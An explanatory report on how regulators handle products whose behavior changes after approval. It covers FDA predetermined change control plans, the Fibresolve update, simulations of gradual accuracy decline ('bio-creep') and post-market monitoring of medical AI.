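# Regulating products whose behavior changes after approval, from medical devices to AI

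## Why is a product that changes after approval hard to regulate?

Governments require sellers of risky products, such as cars, pacemakers and X-ray machines, to show that the products are safe before selling them to the public. Usually a regulator, a test laboratory or the maker checks a design or sample once against written requirements, and the law then presumes that every unit sold matches the one that passed. This works well enough for a wheelchair, which will be more worn after five years but will still do the same things.

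Software often doesn't fit that presumption, and software built with artificial intelligence (AI) fits it even less. A program that looks for tumors in scans, a car that drives itself and a program that trades shares can each behave differently a year after approval, whether or not the maker has changed the code. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, describes this problem at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, but an AI-enabled device will probably change over its life.

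### What an approval covers

Type approval, the European system for cars, shows the logic most clearly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), an authority certifies a "type" of vehicle, which is a group of vehicles that share a listed set of features. The manufacturer then issues a certificate with each car, declaring that it conforms to the approved type. The approval is based on a small sample of about a dozen or more pre-production cars, according to a European Commission FAQ, *New EU type-approval rules for safer and cleaner cars*.

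Regulators also check that later cars will match those few. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), requires evidence of "conformity of production". VCA's *What is CoP?* (2023) says the maker must run a quality system, keep a written plan of its tests and inspections during production, and accept a site visit at least every three years. The maker must also have change control, so that a plant updates the approval documents before altering a part. These checks center on the factory, but a car can receive new software years after it leaves.

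The United States does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and must take reasonable care in declaring that each one meets the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA (2020), counted more than 60 of these standards. The agency typically enforces them by buying new cars that manufacturers have already certified and testing those cars.

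The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes three main routes to market for medical devices, based on risk. A device of low to moderate risk that resembles one already on the market can go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the old one. If no similar device exists, the maker can ask for De Novo classification. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the strictest route, which requires independent proof that the device is safe and effective.

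Most AI devices take the comparative route, 510(k). The FDA's list held about 1,450 AI-enabled devices in June 2026, and Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, put the share that came through 510(k) at over 90%. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, gives 96% and regards the figure as a sign of failure, arguing that lawmakers designed 510(k) to spare devices from safety and efficacy testing. The FDA, by contrast, says that reviewers examine safety and performance data in every case, that the average submission exceeds 1,000 pages, and that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices a year undergo a recall in the two more serious classes. The recall figure is weak evidence that AI devices are safe, because a recall starts when somebody notices a fault, and a gradual loss of accuracy may be hard to notice. Li and colleagues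 also found that only about a tenth of the public summaries for AI devices described a prospective study, one that collects its cases after the study begins instead of drawing on old records.

The European Union uses conformity assessment for many products, including the AI systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk. The provider must show, with technical documentation, that the system meets the law's requirements before it can carry the CE mark, the maker's formal declaration of compliance. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) interpret the Act as containing a rule about identity, because it has to specify when an altered system still counts as the one that passed and when it needs a new assessment. This question rarely arises for a product that doesn't change.

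### Four ways behavior can change

Most simply, a product changes when its maker updates it. A company sells software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, trains it on new images, and sends hospitals a version that catches more lesions. The new version may well be better, but regulators cleared the software based on evidence about the old one. Automated cars raise the same problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) points out that a long record of miles without a crash becomes less reliable as evidence when the company keeps updating the software, since the current version may drive differently from the one that built up the record.

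A regulator also can't assume that a small change in software has a small effect. Kim gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed several patients in the 1980s. Kim traces the deaths to software that the maker reused from an earlier device without fully checking whether it suited the new one. Yet software makers issue fixes constantly, and fully reviewing each one would be slow and expensive for everyone. Kim calls this the "update problem".

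A product can also learn in use. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, distinguishes "locked" from "adaptive" algorithms, and much of the later debate relies on this distinction. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input, and does not change with use. Examples include a fixed decision tree and a complex classifier whose maker has finished training it. An adaptive algorithm changes its own behavior through a defined learning process. It first learns, for instance from new cases that join its training data, and then an update puts the new version into use. The same scan may therefore produce a different result after an update.

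Suppose two hospitals, one with older patients than the other, install identical copies of a program that adapts to its hospital's patients. After a year, the copies may give different results for the same scan, and both may differ from the version the regulator examined. Ferrario and Hatherley note that copies of one system can diverge when sites differ in their data or update schedules. In 2019 the problem was still mostly a future one, because the AI software the FDA had authorized typically contained only locked algorithms.

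A product with a locked algorithm can still behave differently after approval. The maker can replace the algorithm with a newer one. A locked algorithm can also suffer from drift, a change in performance caused by changed inputs or surroundings while the system itself stays the same. Studies that the Congressional Research Service reviewed found that partially automated cars and driving sensors had trouble with snow, work zones, and worn or temporary road markings. A car that steers by painted lines may therefore drive worse as the paint wears off, even if its code hasn't changed since approval.

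Finally, a product that chooses its own actions can meet a situation that nobody tested. Suppose a driverless taxi comes upon a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road, around a fallen tree. The approval rested on a list of situations that did not include this one, so the taxi's response may surprise its maker even if the software is exactly what passed every test and the city has not changed.

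These differences affect which rules will work. A duty to notify the regulator of every change covers a maker's update, but it covers learning in use only if the law counts each learned adjustment as a change. It does not cover drift, because the maker has changed nothing and may not know that anything is wrong. Nor does it cover the case of the taxi and the fallen tree. A regulator can address these last two problems only with information from the product in use, or with limits on what the product may do in any situation.

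Ferrario and Hatherley reject a ban on changes after approval, because a frozen system gradually becomes less suited to its conditions as they change. But they think updates cause problems too. A radiologist who works with a program for a year learns when to trust it and where it tends to go wrong, and an update can make that knowledge out of date without warning. Changing the system also undermines the regulator's evidence about it.

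The FDA has responded by spreading its oversight over the whole life of a device, in part by authorizing some future changes in advance. Kim objects that this shifts the burden from review before sale to surveillance afterwards, where Kim thinks the agency has a poor record. The objection has force, but it doesn't justify going back to relying on review before sale. A stricter test before sale would give better evidence about the version tested, but none about the version a hospital is running three years later.

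### A speeding driver and a speeding car

Much of the law on dangerous products concerns the people who use them. If someone drives an ordinary car at 140 kilometers an hour where the limit is 100, the police fine the driver and a court may take away the license. Nobody reopens the car's approval, because the driver chose the speed.

Suppose a passenger gives a driverless taxi an address and the taxi drives there at 140. Fining the passenger would achieve nothing, because the software set the speed, and it may be doing the same in every other taxi that runs the same version. The remedy has to reach the company that can correct the software. The FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, took this view when the United Nations adopted its first global rules for automated driving in 2026, arguing in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility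 should not pass to the user while the automated system is driving.

The first case concerns user conduct, meaning what a person does with a product. The second concerns the product's own behavior. For an AI model this is called model behavior, and it covers what the model says or does in response to its inputs, including actions nobody asked for. Having a chatbot write fraudulent emails is user conduct. If a chatbot answers an innocent question about medication with a dangerous dose, that is model behavior, and no rule about users would prevent it.

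Car regulators could once leave the choice of speed to traffic law, and many US vehicle standards still assume a driver with pedals and a steering wheel. For example, NHTSA's test of electronic stability control uses a machine to turn the steering wheel through a precise maneuver, so the test doesn't work on a car without a steering wheel.

Some cases fall between the two. In a partially automated car, the system steers and brakes while the driver has a duty to supervise, so a crash can involve a failure by both. Similarly, developers train or program chatbots to refuse certain requests, but Coglianese and Crum (2025) observe in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that a few cleverly worded prompts can sometimes get round these guardrails. A person who does this has misused the product, but the model has also done something its developer tried to prevent. A legislature could reasonably aim a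 rule at either the misuse or the model's failure.

### Models with no single purpose

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known kind. The FDA and many researchers call such systems foundation models. Coglianese and Crum add to the definition that the developer does not know many of the tasks beforehand, which matters a good deal to a regulator.

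Approval depends heavily on knowing what a product will be used for. When the FDA decides whether a new device is substantially equivalent to an old one, it compares their intended uses along with their technology and test results. In its 2019 paper, the agency sorts medical software into four risk categories, based on what the output is for (to treat or diagnose, to guide care, or only to inform it) and how serious the patient's condition is. Software that reads mammograms fits into one of these categories, and its maker can test it on mammograms with known diagnoses and count the errors. A general-purpose model might summarize a journal article for a medical student and then answer a stranger's question about chest pain. It belongs in several categories or in none, and no set of test questions represents everything that people will ask it. One study that Coglianese and Crum cite sorted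 the uses of large language models into at least a hundred types.

Coglianese and Crum compare these models to a Swiss army knife, whose maker cannot list everything that owners will do with it. Societies regulate knives through many separate rules, including limits on carrying them in public, bans in aircraft cabins, licenses for surgeons, and criminal or civil liability for people who hurt others. The comparison shows well why one rule will not cover every use. It is less helpful on model behavior, because a knife does not act on its own, and nearly all knife rules apply to the people who hold them. In a footnote, Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that one could also see AI as an agent whose behavior needs regulating, more like an expert who takes on very varied work. They think their argument about variety still holds on that view, and it probably does. But seeing AI as an agent raises the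 same question as the speeding taxi, of who must answer for conduct that no user chose.

Regulation is easier when a company builds the model into a product with a narrower job, such as drafting legal documents or taking notes during medical appointments. Coglianese and Crum point out that an expert in the field can then judge the likely uses and how well the tool performs. A regulator could test the note-taker much as it tests other software. But if the model's developer replaces it with a new version, the note-taker may start to write different notes, even though the company that sells it has not changed its own code.

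## How does the FDA approve changes to a device before they are made?

The FDA authorizes changes in advance mainly through a predetermined change control plan, or PCCP. In the plan, a company lists the changes it expects to make to a device and explains how it will test each one. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorizes both, the company can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

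Plans are optional, and they cover only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, broadly those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Companies can already make smaller changes if they document them in their own records. With a plan, the FDA decides on a significant change before the new version exists. It has no test results yet, so it must judge the design of the test and the score the new version must reach.

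### How the plans became law

The FDA proposed these plans in its 2019 discussion paper. In December 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to accept them by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA had let companies include plans in their submissions for some time before that (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

Section 515C (*§ 360e–4* in the U.S. Code) exempts planned changes from a new submission. The FDA can authorize a plan only if the device is safe and effective without those changes, so a company can't sell an inadequate product now on the promise of a better version later. A device on the 510(k) route must also remain substantially equivalent to the older device it was compared with.

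Congress also required companies seeking 510(k) clearance to compare a new device only with the version of an existing device that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan. Without this rule, companies could build a chain of comparisons on versions that the FDA had never reviewed.

The law covers all devices, with or without software, as FDA staff pointed out in a January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025). For devices that use AI, the agency published separate draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024.

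A new version replaced the 2024 text in August 2025. The FDA's summary of the current version, also titled *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes the same three-part plan and routes to market. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the new version includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, as the 2024 text did. FDA guidance consists of recommendations, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the underlying law.

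### What a plan contains

One of the hypothetical devices in the FDA's 2024 text is a program for intensive care units. It reads signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants to retrain it on more data so that it raises fewer false alarms.

The plan opens with a description of modifications. For this device, the maker would promise to reduce false alarms significantly while keeping sensitivity, the share of unstable patients that the program catches, within a stated margin of the original figure. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each justified and specific enough to test. The maker should also state how often it expects to update the device, whether the software will make the changes automatically, and whether every customer will get the same version.

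The modification protocol, usually the most technical part, explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components.

The FDA asks first about data management, which covers how the maker will collect and label new data and keep them in separate sets. Developers use training data to build the model, tuning data to choose among candidate versions, and test data to measure how well the final version performs. They should not have access to the test data during development, because a model can do well on cases used to develop it and still do badly on new patients. The test data should represent the patients the device is for and should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The FDA also asks how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that the results reflect current patients and care.

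The section on retraining lists which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a date, a certain amount of new data, or signs of drift. A plan can therefore give a maker a quick way to correct drift, but only if the maker monitors for it.

The maker sets the measures, statistical tests and passing scores for performance evaluation in advance. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Comparing with the original guards against a slow decline, in which each update is slightly worse than the last but still close enough to pass. If a new version fails, the maker should record the failure and not release the change. It may repeat the test if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This exception is sensible when, say, someone has loaded the wrong files, but the maker decides whether it applies.

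In the update procedures, the maker describes how it will install the new version, inform users and monitor the device afterwards. The FDA suggests that makers consider, among other questions, whether they can return devices to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

The last part of the plan is the impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients, and explains how the planned tests will control those risks. The maker also considers how one change might affect another, and how all the changes together would affect the device. In the intensive care example, fewer false alarms would mean fewer interruptions for the staff, but the retrained program might miss warning signs in a group of patients who were rare in the new data.

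The FDA may ask for revisions during its review. If it can't resolve its concerns about the plan, it may still authorize the device once the maker withdraws the plan. When the FDA does authorize a plan, it records the plan's title and version number in its letter so both sides know which text applies. Later revisions to the plan generally need a new submission.

When an update is ready, the maker checks that the plan lists the change and that it has followed the protocol, including reaching the passing scores. If so, it documents the change and releases the update without first showing the FDA the test results. The maker should produce the same evidence it would have submitted without the plan, but keep it in its own files. If it later makes a new submission for the device, it should summarize the updates so far, and the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

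The FDA's initial review of the protocol is important because a maker can follow its plan exactly and still release a poor update if the passing score is too low or the test patients are unrepresentative.

### Which changes qualify

The FDA describes three types of change that may suit a plan. A maker can retrain a model to improve its accuracy, using the same kind of data from the same kind of patients. It can change the device's inputs, for example by adding another brand of scanner or the patient's age. Or it can improve the device for a particular group of the patients already served, once it has enough data on that group.

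Planned changes must keep the device within its intended use, meaning its general purpose. They should normally also keep the same indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for, because the FDA finds it hard to judge in advance whether a device would be safe and effective for new ones. The FDA allows a few exceptions, such as specifying that the device can work with an additional component. Whether a change is suitable for a plan also depends on the device's risks, so the FDA might accept a change for one device and refuse it for another.

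The FDA's hypothetical scenarios show where it draws the line:

| Device | Change the maker can make under its plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within the agreed margin | A claim that the program can predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion analysis | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the agreed specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients instead of doctors |
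| Feeding tube checks on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |
| Ventilator settings | Better recommendations for patients with one condition, at certain sites | The same improvement, if the maker measures it against a different reference standard than the plan specifies |

In the intensive care case, the new ability emerged unintentionally from retraining that the plan allowed. The FDA would still require a submission before the maker could advertise the ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The ventilator case is stricter, because a change that the FDA agreed to falls outside the plan if the maker just tests it in a different way.

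The FDA will also consider plans for automatic updates, which would cover the adaptive algorithms described in its 2019 paper. It regards these updates as more complex and suggests that makers set clear limits on how far the software may change and discuss their plans with reviewers before applying. None of the agency's scenarios describes an automatic update, so makers have little indication of what the FDA would accept.

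A plan may also allow updates that differ between hospitals or between patients. The maker has to explain which local conditions justify a local change, and the instructions for each version should cover any site-specific modifications. Copies of the same program may then legally differ, which makes monitoring harder because the version at one site could perform badly even when average results across all sites are good.

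### What users must be told, and what happens if a maker departs from its plan

The FDA recommends that makers state in the labeling, which includes the instructions for use, that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized plan. They should also explain that updates may change the device's performance, its inputs or how people use it. After an update, makers should describe what changed, how the device now performs and what data support the change. They should leave planned changes out of the labeling until they make them, since these could mislead users about the version they have.

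The FDA also wants public summaries of devices to outline the planned changes, the test methods and the scores that a new version must reach, though makers may withhold trade secrets. Most of this is advice, but section 515C lets the FDA require a plan to include suitable labeling, performance standards and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended. The guidance leaves some harder matters as questions for the maker, such as whether users will be able to decline an update, and whether anyone will tell an earlier patient if the new version would give that patient a meaningfully different result.

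A company departs from its plan if it releases a significant change that the plan doesn't list, or a listed change not made in the agreed way. The device then generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for a product that a company may not sell across state lines. The FDA can seize the devices or seek a court order to stop the sales. A company doesn't have to make a planned change, and it can send the FDA a new submission instead of using the plan.

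These penalties are severe, but the FDA first has to discover the departure, and the evidence is in the maker's records. The agency therefore relies heavily on the maker's quality system, the internal procedures for controlling design, testing and production. Whether the FDA can insist on a good quality system before authorizing a plan depends on the device's route to market. Under premarket approval, the FDA must refuse a plan if the maker's production methods and controls break the quality rules. Under 510(k), the route that most AI devices take, it may refuse a plan for breaking these rules only if the violation is likely to create a serious risk to health.

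### A worked example: Fibresolve

IMVARIA's Fibresolve is a program that checks chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish this disease from more than 200 similar conditions, and when scans are inconclusive, a patient may need a surgical biopsy, which carries risks. The FDA authorized Fibresolve in 2024 through the De Novo route (DEN220040). In its decision summary, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the agency describes the output as information for doctors to use alongside the rest of their assessment.

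*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), co-written by company staff, describes how IMVARIA updated the program under a plan. Version 1 used only the CT scan. Version 2 combines the original model with a second one of a different design, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of these is missing, the program uses version 1. The FDA's guidance gives age as an example of an input that a plan might add, but adding a second model is a bigger change than retraining the first.

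The new version had to meet the same endpoints as the original. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it identified, had to be above 30%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it correctly ruled out, had to be above 80%. It also had to pass a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new version is not worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin. IMVARIA had set this margin at 10 percentage points in its protocol.

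The company trained the second model on the same group of more than 2,000 patients it had used to develop version 1. The age, sex and lung capacity data were available for 63% of the training cases. The company then ran both versions on 300 patients from two US centers, none of whom appeared in the training data. Of these, 83 had the disease and 217 had other lung conditions. Surgical tissue samples supported the diagnosis in about 95% of cases. The same 300 patients had provided the main evidence for version 1.

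Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues give results for all 300 patients and for the 137 with thin-slice scans, the detailed kind on which doctors should use the program:

| Patients | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| All 300 | Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Sensitivity | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Specificity | 82.5% | 84.5% |

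Across all 300 patients, version 2 found three more people with the disease, 37 instead of 34, and raised three fewer false alarms. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval, −1.2 to 9.1) and specificity by 1.4 points (−0.5 to 3.7). Both intervals include zero, so the improvement could be due to chance, as the researchers acknowledge. But the possible losses are far smaller than 10 points, so version 2 easily passed the non-inferiority test. It also met both endpoints on the full group.

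The evidence is weaker for the patients who matter most. In the thin-slice group, the confidence interval for specificity runs from 76.0% to 90.4%, so 137 patients were too few to establish that the true figure is above 80%. Each version also found only 11.8% of cases among patients with mild disease, whose lung capacity was still above 75% of the expected value.

Testing both versions on the same patients efficiently isolates the effect of an update, since any difference in results must come from the software. It reveals much less about how the program performs today. The patients came from registries and trials that collected cases between 2005 and 2018, and about 86% of them were white. If scanners or patients have changed since then, both versions could have become less accurate, and this comparison would not show it.

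It isn't entirely clear when the FDA authorized the plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that the agency authorized it as part of the original De Novo decision. However, the agency's database (FDA, 2025) lists a separate 510(k) clearance for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)" on November 7, 2025, a little over four months after IMVARIA applied. In the clearance letter, the FDA told the company that it had reviewed and cleared a plan as part of that decision. That plan may have been a revision of an earlier one or the first the agency authorized for the device.

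### The international principles of 2026

Other regulators have taken up the idea. The FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, jointly set out five guiding principles, which the MHRA published as *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. On August 6, 2026, a wider group, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), finalized a fuller document, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

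IMDRF also has five principles. A plan should contain specific changes within the device's original purpose and reflect the risks involved. The maker should gather evidence throughout the device's life, keep users and regulators informed, and manage the plan as part of overseeing the device from development onwards. A plan has almost the same three parts as in the United States, although IMDRF calls the modification protocol a "change plan".

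IMDRF's document covers all medical device software, whether or not it uses AI, but no other devices. The US statute applies to devices of every kind, and Al-Faruque notes that companies could also use the FDA's approach for changes to manufacturing processes. The FDA lists types of change that may suit a plan for an AI device, while IMDRF leaves that choice to each country. IMDRF's document has no legal force, and some countries don't accept such plans.

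IMDRF also records disagreements among the countries that accept these plans. Some may not let a maker adapt software to a single hospital or patient, which the FDA is willing to consider. Some may let a maker make minor revisions to its plan without new authorization, while the FDA generally expects a new submission. Countries also differ on which changes need a regulator's permission, and therefore on what belongs in a plan. As a result, a company may be free to release an update in one country while it waits for permission in another.

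IMDRF acknowledges that adding a plan to an application makes it take longer to prepare and review, and may delay the device's launch. It suggests that a company worried about this could leave the plan out of its first application and submit it with the first significant change instead. By then the company would have seen how the device performs in hospitals, which should help it choose changes worth planning for.

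## Do pre-agreed change plans work in practice?

Most makers of AI devices have not used pre-agreed change plans so far, and there seems to be no study of whether patients do better or worse when makers use them. The available studies count the devices that have a plan and check how much of each plan the public can read. Statisticians have also simulated repeated updates to a device and found that some simple approval rules let its accuracy fall.

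### How many devices have a plan

In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for all 168 machine learning-enabled devices authorized in 2024. They found pre-agreed change plans for 28 (16.7%), of which 15 were radiology devices.

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a research letter by Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (JAMA Health Forum, May 2026), covered a longer period and found a much smaller share. The researchers used FDA databases to identify 794 AI-enabled devices that the agency authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of these, or 5.4%, had an authorized plan. Eglovitch (2026) summarizes the results in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

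A third count, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, covers radiology up to April 2026 and found 34 devices with plans among the 870 radiology AI devices on the FDA's list. Many of the 870 reached the market before plans existed, so this share (about 4%) understates current use. The FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025.

These counts conflict. The 28 devices from 2024 and the 22 radiology devices from 2025 add up to 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found across all specialties over three years. Inconsistent FDA records may be part of the reason, since the agency's database and its summaries of individual devices didn't match for 9 of the 34 radiology devices. The true share is uncertain, but in all three studies a large majority of devices had no plan.

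### What the public can read

Dabek and colleagues also checked how much of each plan was public. Of the 43 plans, about 90% had a public list of changes, 83% a description of the protocol, 74% an explanation of how the maker would notify users, and 72% an impact assessment. 72% of the plans had all four.

In the radiology review, the researchers scored public documents out of 8, using a scale they derived from the FDA's guidance. Scores ranged from 0 to 8, with a mean of 5. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring of the device's performance, or a level of drift that would lead the maker to retrain it. Makers may have included these details in the confidential plan, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the device can't check whether they did.

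### Why makers hold back

Nobody has established why so few makers use plans. Dabek and colleagues refer only to "unidentified barriers", and note that both experienced and less experienced companies had obtained plans. Almarie and colleagues suggest that makers are unsure how to manage a changing model under the FDA's expectations, which are still new. This is plausible, but their study used public documents and did not survey companies.

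Makers may also decide against a plan because it takes extra preparation and review, and the ordinary route is not always very slow. Machine learning devices that went through 510(k) in 2024 took a median of 151 days from submission to clearance. A company that expects one significant update every two years might reasonably prefer to wait five months for clearance rather than agree on detailed tests in advance.

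The effect on patients would be difficult to study at present. The FDA's authorization records show that a maker has a plan, but not whether it has released any updates under it. The comparison of the two Fibresolve versions by Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues is a rare published study of an actual update, and it measured accuracy on stored scans, not patient outcomes.

### How small losses add up

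Suppose a program catches 90% of cancers, and its plan allows any update that lowers this rate by no more than 2 percentage points from the previous version. The first update could lower it to 88%, the second to 86%, and the fifth to 80%. Every update would pass, but the program would now miss twice as many cancers as the original.

Statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep". The term comes from drug research, where a new drug can sometimes be accepted even if it is slightly worse than an existing one, and then becomes the standard for the next. The problem is more serious with software because companies can update it quickly and easily.

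Comparing each update with the original version prevents this decline. The limit then stays at 88%, so the first update passes but the second, at 86%, fails.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) compared several approval rules in simulations of a program that gives a yes-or-no diagnosis. An update passed if tests showed that it was better in sensitivity or specificity and no more than 5 points worse in the other.

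In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The two measures took turns, so both gradually declined. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end:

| Approval rule | Proposals gradually get worse | Proposals improve, then fall and rise |
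|---|---|---|
| Keep the original version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing updates only with the latest version led to a loss of about 7 points in the first simulation. Comparing them only with the original worked well in that simulation but badly in the second, because the original was so much worse than later versions that updates could beat it too easily. Only the strictest rule, which compares an update with every earlier approved version, worked well in both.

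The FDA's advice to compare each update with both the original and the latest version only partly protects against gradual decline. Suppose a device starts at 80% sensitivity, improves to 90%, and then loses 2 points in each of five updates. If a 2-point loss from the latest version is acceptable, all five updates pass both comparisons, since none is worse than the original, and the device ends up back at 80%. A maker could prevent this by also comparing each update with the best version so far.

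But strict rules delay good updates. In another simulation, where every proposed update was a real improvement of 4 points, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the whole run under the strictest rule and 79.0% when every update went through without a test.

### Testing many updates

A harmful update can also pass by luck, because a test covers a limited number of patients. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a harmful update, and a maker proposes 20 harmful updates over several years, the chance that at least one passes is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the tests are independent.

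In practice, updates to one device tend to share training data and test patients, so their results are related, which would usually lower the figure. A maker could bring the overall risk back to about 5% by allowing each test an error rate of only 0.25%, but it would then need many more patients to show that a good update is safe. Feng and colleagues instead give the maker a fixed error budget. Each test uses up part of it, which the maker gets back after a set period.

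The wording of the passing rule also greatly affects whether a harmful update is approved. In a worked example from *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026), the true loss is four times the permitted margin and the test is imprecise. A rule that blocks an update only when the test detects harm approves this update 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a rule that requires evidence that any loss is within that margin.

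Reusing the same test patients is another problem. Makers have an incentive to do it because good test data are expensive, and experts often have to label every case. But if developers keep the changes that score well on those patients and drop the rest, they can gradually fit the software to the test set without ever training on it. The scores then rise while performance on new patients stays the same or falls. Fibresolve's maker tested both versions on the same 300 patients, which probably does little harm for one update but would be a concern by the tenth.

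The best protection is to collect new test cases for each update. Where this costs too much, developers can be told only whether an update passed, not its score, which gives them less information for fitting later updates to the test set. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) combines this restriction with statistical corrections for reusing the test set, designed for the fairly small test sets common in medicine.

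These methods work less well when patients or medical practice change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) reports that earlier safeguards against bio-creep control errors only if the distribution of the data stays the same. Feng and colleagues simulated a population in which the better of two versions kept changing. Sensitivity averaged 68.7% under their strictest rule, compared with 71.2% if the maker never updated the device. This is a serious limitation because changes in patients and practice are one of the main reasons to update a device. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review a device thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic rules handling the updates in between.

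### BRIDGE: separating choice from judgment

In *BRIDGE*, an October preprint, Sunaryono (2026) tested a method for deciding whether to accept an update using only data the maker has already labeled. Developers often test many candidate versions on one set of cases and accept the best if it beats the current version on those same cases. Sunaryono calls this the naive rule. With the 173 candidates used in most of these experiments, the best one will often look better than it is.

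BRIDGE divides the cases into three parts, chooses a candidate update using two of them, and scores it on the third. It repeats this until each part has been the test set once. It then resamples the combined results 20,000 times to estimate how much the gain could vary by chance, and accepts the update only if the gain exceeds half a percentage point in at least 95% of the resamples.

Sunaryono ran both rules on 76 real datasets and tasks and on 1,400 synthetic tasks, in five collections, then checked each accepted update on separate cases that neither rule had used. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates accepted under the naive rule were no better than the current version, compared with at most 1.7% under BRIDGE. Small gains were the least reliable. When the naive rule showed a gain of half a point or less, 38% to 64% of the updates were false improvements.

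Because of this caution, BRIDGE kept only 34% to 80% of the worthwhile updates that the naive rule accepted. Setting aside some of the data for a final test produced similarly few false improvements, although BRIDGE accepted 1.1 to 1.9 times as many updates as this method did. A maker could therefore get much of the protection against false improvements from an ordinary held-out test set.

The medical evidence is weaker. It covers 12 tasks built from old records, including those from mammography, intensive care and health surveys. None of the 1,199 updates that BRIDGE accepted was a false improvement, compared with 20% under the naive rule. But the 12 tasks came from only six sources, and the difference was not statistically significant across those sources. An earlier run on the same tasks also failed one of the study's preset criteria.

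The accepted updates raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000. They still counted as improvements because the chosen measure gave one correctly flagged patient the same weight as four false alarms. A hospital with too few staff to follow up all those patients might not consider the updates improvements.

BRIDGE also evaluates only one update at a time. Sunaryono tested it on tabular data, while most AI devices analyze medical images. Requiring a real gain should protect against bio-creep, but it would also block an update that lets the software work with another scanner at the same accuracy, a change the FDA allows in pre-agreed plans.

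### Monitoring after approval

Some evidence supports Kim's view that the FDA has a poor record of monitoring products after sale. The clearest concerns the agency's database of adverse events, such as injuries and malfunctions. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after approval, points out that the database can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that isn't a reportable event.

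*Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) illustrates how a decline in a program's performance can stay hidden. Over a simulated year of use, the program ranked patients by risk as well as before, so a common measure of accuracy barely changed. But the average gap between predicted and actual risk grew from 2 to 12 percentage points. A doctor who treats patients above a certain predicted risk would increasingly treat the wrong ones, though no single case would look like a malfunction. Chakraborty adds that current guidance does not specify how makers should measure safety over time.

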